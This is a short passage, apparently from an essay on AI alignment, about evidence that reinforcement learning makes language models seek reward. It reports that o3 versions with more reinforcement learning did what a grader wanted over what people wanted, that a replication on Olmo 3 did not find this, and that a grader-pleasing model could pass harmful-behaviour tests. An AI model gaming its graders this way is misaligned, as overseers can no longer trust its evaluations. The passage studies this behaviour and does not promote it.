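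Evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and other people wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to show whether the variety of their training explains the different results.

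The selection arithmetic is also a reason to teach good values before reinforcement learning begins. If only 0.1% of answers in the example included reasoning about the grader, one round would raise their share by about 0.03 percentage points instead of 2.9. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they measured harmful behaviour, and a model that had learned to please its graders could have scored well on the same tests.
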